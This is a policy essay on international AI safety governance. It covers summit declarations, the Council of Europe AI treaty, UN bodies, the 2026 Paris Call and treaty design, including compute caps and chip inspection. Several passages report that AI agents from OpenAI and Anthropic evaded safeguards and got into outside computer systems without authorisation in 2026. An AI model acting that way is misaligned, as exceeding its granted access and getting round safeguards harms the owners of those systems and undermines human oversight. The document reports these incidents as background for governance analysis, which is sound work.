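The governments at Seoul had also agreed to work with companies and researchers on proposals about severe risks, for discussion before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A shared view among governments of which risks were intolerable would have limited the companies' freedom to decide that for themselves.

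Ali Knott of Victoria University of Wellington points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the final declaration of the February 2025 summit contains nothing concrete on AI safety. He adds that it doesn't even mention the new International AI Safety Report, which many of the same governments had commissioned fifteen months before. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in France. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Delegates discussed the safety report in a back room, and organisations that wanted to talk about company safety frameworks hurriedly booked hotels elsewhere in the city.

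Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris AI summit agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided questions of national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. The text was too vague for Britain and too closely associated with regulation for the United States, even though a weak agreement is supposed to be easy for everyone to sign.

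The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 drew wider support. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. They agreed to cooperate voluntarily in areas such as access to computing power, skills and the use of AI in science. Leading companies also made new commitments to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. These measures are useful, but they have little to do with the catastrophic risks that the countries at Bletchley had described.

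Participation tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the safety content shrank. The earlier agreements probably did not cause this. The United States had elected a president who opposed regulation, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to get a share of the technology. But the Bletchley countries can be blamed for creating no permanent secretariat and no fixed agenda, which let each host decide what the next summit was about.

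### A treaty waiting for members, and a panel that cannot make rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only legally binding treaty specifically on AI. Parties to this framework convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must also assess risks and offer remedies to people whose rights are violated. These duties apply fully to public authorities. Governments may apply the same duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's duties to companies, while Ukraine chose the looser option. The convention exempts activities that protect national security.

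The convention opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the European Union, in May.

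The EU ratified with a declaration that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. The convention seems to have almost no depth for the EU, because European law already contained the main duties. It could be deeper for a country such as Georgia or Moldova, which has no comparable law, but neither has ratified. The convention hasn't yet had a chance to lead to anything stronger. It hasn't obviously prevented stronger measures either, since governments rarely cite it as a reason not to do more about frontier models.

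In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others. The panel's forty experts serve as individuals and write assessments that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

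Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can set rules or inspect anyone, and neither covers military AI. Dimitrov's test is to read an institution's mandate for what it cannot do, and by that test the Dialogue looks much like the UN Forum on Forests. The panel differs because its members can do their job without making policy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants governments to use both to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks.

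### The Paris Call and the autumn of 2026

Severe risks returned to the agenda in 2026 after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into outside computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported such incidents involving their agents by early September. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) describes lawmakers and UN officials pressing for tighter rules as a result.

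On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It refers to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access. The signatories called for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

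Company leaders asked for some of the same things. At a Security Council meeting two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and rapid reporting of incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both speeches. President Trump, however, told the General Assembly that his government was wholly opposed to controlling AI through what he called a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The same month, he gathered executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

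On 9 November, Macron then hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed at first: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them with ten companies and says that others may still join. By the next day, the version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, but no longer listed the company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

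The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use goes further than most earlier pledges, which concentrated on models nearing release. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether to create a formal mechanism for doing so.

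The wording on outside testing is much softer than in September. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could cite either clause to decline a test it considers inappropriate. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with national safety standards, along with independent evaluation, but only where a national authority has established or recognised such standards.

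Five of the six original countries had called for mandatory testing seven weeks earlier. They may have given way because the Paris Call needed wording that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would sign. It was easy for a prime minister to demand tests in the September appeal, which needed no company's signature. None of these governments has said that the Paris Call replaces what it asked for in September, and the Call lists the September appeal among the efforts it builds on.

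The testing promise in the Paris Call is weaker than one that Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already made. In 2025 they accepted a requirement in the European code of practice to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The Paris text also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks exceed a threshold. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. It sets no deadlines either, although the deadline was the part of the Seoul commitments that most visibly worked. Only five of Seoul's original sixteen companies appear on the Paris list. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI are among the missing, so on paper the companies' commitments now cover less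 of the industry than in 2024.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own version, also credits the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork. Those commitments plausibly shaped the form of the text, since companies and governments by then had two years' practice in writing about frameworks, evaluations and thresholds. They explain less well why the meeting took place in November 2026. The Paris and New Delhi summits had largely dropped AI safety, and governments returned to it after AI agents broke into systems they had no permission to enter. Without those incidents, there might have been no Paris Call, even with the Seoul commitments in place.

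Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked for something stronger. He urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mostly urges governments and investors to build AI capacity in poorer countries. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) adds that the industry is divided. Some leading figures are asking for a slowdown, while others, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, want to press ahead.

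Governments don't have to keep a date set by a Secretary-General, and the American president had rejected the idea two months earlier. Britain wants to take international norms on AI to the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, so the G20 is a better place than the Paris Call to reach the countries that matter most. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the norms.

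## Whether the lessons of other treaties apply to AI

The one-year deadline that Guterres proposed would be short for a treaty. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol and then waited another eight for it to take effect, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). AI rules that took as long might arrive after the systems they were meant to control. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and they need data centres that are hard to hide, so a strong AI treaty might be easier to police than one on forests or biological weapons.

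### Partial institutions or binding limits

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick wrote in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex, or set of overlapping institutions, instead. They thought this suited AI because scientific assessment, technical standards and military uses need different members and can move at different speeds. They also expected treaties to be impossible on many AI issues for some years, so governments would begin with non-binding declarations and norms, which international organisations could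 gradually build into their work.

Klein and Patrick acknowledged that such a system would have gaps and overlaps, and that dissatisfied governments could look for a more lenient forum. They cited cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement between major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented. Brookings, an American think tank, also prefers expanding the existing range of institutions to consolidating them.

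Some supporters say that weak agreements will lead to strong ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that soft law can "create momentum toward stronger treaty-based regimes". One of its models is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which governments have used since 1996 to coordinate export controls on weapons and related technology. Wassenaar shows that soft coordination can last, but it still isn't a treaty, so it doesn't show that such coordination turns into binding law. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) makes the milder claim that a non-binding start is not necessarily bad, because governments deliberately made their early human rights commitments broad rather than deep. Those commitments did lead to treaties, but slowly. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main covenants based on it took effect in 1976.

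Others want binding limits from the start. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty that would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. In September 2025 more than 200 former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer may cross, with robust enforcement. By early December 2026 governments had not done so.

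The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The agreement would ban large training runs and some research, and allow force as a last resort against a country that went ahead.

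Even these campaigners accept some small steps. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes limits that would build on the companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to a ban. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration, and the two countries would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems and test ways of checking on each other. However, Scher and colleagues reject weak versions of some parts of the plan. If countries could choose which chips to register, each would assume that the other was hiding some, and the suspicion could bring down the whole agreement.

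Cihon and colleagues warn more clearly of harm. They write that an ineffective central institution "may become a blockade against better efforts", and that if it failed publicly it could discredit better proposals. They think a badly designed central body could be worse than many separate ones. Their warning is about weak bodies that claim to cover the whole problem. It applies less to the scattered institutions that Klein and Patrick expect, because governments that find one of those useless can turn to another.

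### Thirty months

Governments took thirty months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much AI could change in that time. The paper comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures their "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. On tasks that are largely software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

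If the length of the tasks that models can do doubled every 3.6 months, it would double about 8.3 times in thirty months, a roughly 320-fold increase. Models that could do a task that takes a person one working day when governments signed a first convention could then do one that takes more than a working year when governments signed the protocol.

This illustrates the pace and is not a forecast, because a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference to the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a 10 percent change would lower the factor to about 190 or raise it to about 610. METR (2026) found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give a factor of about 20.

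Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than the tests. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend overstate the length of the tasks that models reliably complete inside their own companies, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. A constant gap wouldn't change the factor of 320, because both figures would grow at the same rate. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so ability at real work is growing more slowly than the tests suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the length of time a model can work.

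Rapid AI progress is an argument both for skipping weak agreements, because governments may not have time for a second round, and for taking whatever they can get now, because they may not have time to hold out for something better. The length of past negotiations doesn't settle which argument is stronger. Cihon and colleagues note that the first round of tariff cuts took eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with about 125 parties, took 91 months.

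The pace of AI development counts against first agreements that work slowly. British officials attended acid rain meetings for more than a decade before their government accepted a large cut in sulphur, and even then cheaper gas probably mattered more. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, nobody can rely on years of meetings to change reluctant governments. A promise with a deadline a few months off, like the one companies made at Seoul, could still have an effect in time.

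Even a strong agreement would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues would hold a review conference every three years. At METR's current pace, that is ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. They acknowledge that the interval may be too long and would let a technical body change the limits between conferences unless the governing council objected.

### What governments could undo

The 1987 cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals were too small, but governments later tightened them and the ozone layer began to recover. Some mistakes with AI would be much harder to correct. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later treaty could recover every copy. Scher and colleagues add that after someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections.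 A weak agreement that allowed one such model could therefore make a strong agreement harder to design.

This favours setting strict limits early, at least on the most dangerous systems, because governments could relax them later. But a strict agreement can be hard to undo. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the earlier arms and environmental treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending the whole treaty. He warns that some people might try to keep limits on AI after it was safe to lift them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each have to agree to any amendment, so either could keep the ban in place. Finke suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for loosening the limits. This reverses the usual sequence, in which governments start with a loose agreement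 and hope to tighten it.

How much weight irreversible harm deserves depends on how likely it is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and argue that it justifies giving up some of AI's benefits for decades. A government that thought the chance was one in a million would consider the same delay a serious mistake, because of the benefits lost.

Governments could easily reverse a halt in training, since the chips would still exist. Lockwood and Thomas found that some reversibility can help cooperation, because each side can respond to cheating by reducing its own cooperation. For modest limits on AI, this favours small, reversible steps. But the threat of retaliation works only if the other side has time to respond. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and notes that one developer built a frontier data centre in about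 four months. If a few months of secret training could produce a decisive advantage, the response might come too late.

### How few have to agree

Few countries can build the most capable AI models, so Scher and colleagues would give only the United States and China initial seats on the council that runs their agreement. This concentration makes AI more like CFCs, which a few companies produced, than like carbon dioxide, which everyone emits. It also weakens the case for a broad, undemanding agreement, since signatures from fifty more countries would add little if those countries don't train such models. Downs's alternative, a strict agreement among a few states that others join later, is more practical for AI than for climate. Three governments agreed on the partial test ban quickly once they dropped the demands that divided them.

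But either of the two countries can also block any useful agreement, and neither has signed the Paris Call. Cihon and colleagues observe that new technologies are especially hard to govern when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments. Both are true of AI. An undemanding agreement may be the only kind that includes both countries, but including rivals can have some value in itself. Klein and Patrick thought Britain was prudent to invite China to Bletchley, because wider participation on some issues can temper competition between countries.

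Companies make many of the decisions that a treaty would have to change. Chesterman emphasises that they choose what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards. Governments can still stop them by restricting exports of the necessary chips, but their willingness to do so changes with elections. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models, and its successor declined to enforce the rule. A treaty would face the same problem as Battaglini and Harstad's breakable agreements, which last only until a government that dislikes them takes office.

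The number of countries that matter to an AI agreement will probably grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect another country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So a small, strict agreement would give its members time, but they would need to use it to bring in or restrain everyone else who might catch up.

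### What inspectors could find

Negotiators on nuclear tests and biological weapons repeatedly failed to agree on inspections. But AI's physical infrastructure is easier to inspect than a microbiology laboratory. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can photograph such sites and the power lines that supply them.

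Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than several leading Chinese and American open models had needed by 2025. They would also move any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, into monitored buildings. They base their schedule for finding chips on how long a secret site of each size would take to reach the training limit.

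| Chips at one site | Time to reach the training limit | When inspectors should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Inspectors would have to check how chips are used as well as find them, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to tell the difference. Companies and armed forces would probably object that this exposed their secrets, as American officials did about biological inspections. Some chips are also hard to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million advanced chips into China by late 2025.

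Better methods also keep reducing the computation that developers need. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is a reduction of about 16 times over thirty months. To give the same protection after that time, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one, and inspectors would be searching offices and homes. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people able to do it. That part of the treaty would face a problem much closer to that of biological weapons, because the research can be done without a large building.

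Delay made nuclear test bans easier to verify because seismologists got better at detecting underground explosions, but it may well make AI agreements harder to verify unless engineers first develop reliable devices that show what each chip is doing. A weak AI agreement therefore does more harm than a weak test ban if it postpones serious inspection by several years.

A different weak agreement could slow that decline. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the major powers started tracking every AI chip now, a secret data centre would become much less likely. It also raises the idea of banning data centres in bunkers or submarines. Neither measure would stop anyone from training a model, so both would count as shallow, but they would keep a later treaty enforceable. Beccherle and Tirole recommended a similar interim deal for climate, to stop governments from making later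 talks harder. But governments that expected strict limits to follow would have a reason to hide chips before tracking began. The agreements from Bletchley to the Paris Call don't include chip tracking.

### Waiting for an accident

Some people think a crisis could suddenly make weak institutions useful. Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". In his examples, the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A serious AI accident might likewise persuade governments to accept rules they now refuse. If they already had a body with expert staff and regular meetings, they could agree on those rules before the alarm faded.

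The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two binding conventions through the IAEA, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. They could hardly have done this so quickly without an existing agency. The IAEA had itself grown stronger before Chernobyl. Governments approved its statute in 1956, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that its mandate later expanded under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

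But a weak body already in place could help leaders avoid strict rules after an accident. They could refer the matter to it, promise a review and wait for public attention to move on. This would be the blockade that Cihon and colleagues describe. Chernobyl gives this argument some support too. The 1986 conventions covered what to do after an accident and didn't set binding standards for building or running reactors, and the safety convention adopted in 1994 relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports. However, many governments regarded reactor safety as a national matter and might have refused strict standards even if the IAEA had never existed.

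The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were a smaller test. Some governments responded by demanding mandatory testing but had settled for less by the time they signed the Paris Call. But the softer wording came from a newly convened meeting with companies, so an older institution didn't weaken the demands in this case. The UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue also didn't stop Guterres from asking for more.

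An accident might also fail to unite governments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses scholars who contrast today's disagreement about AI risks with the unified response to Hiroshima. Even after Hiroshima, governments took eleven years to agree on the IAEA's statute. An AI accident might instead lead each government to blame a rival's company and speed up its own work. The first serious accident might also be irreversible. At the launch of the red lines campaign, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French safety group CeSIA, said the goal was to prevent large and potentially irreversible risks, "not to react after a major incident occurs", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025).

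A non-profit has already published a treaty text, so governments that want to be ready for an AI accident don't need a weak agreement to produce one. They would need inspectors who understand data centres, a reasonably complete list of where the chips are, and American and Chinese officials who are used to dealing with each other. These take months or years to put in place, and an agreement that funded them would prepare governments much better than another declaration of principles would.
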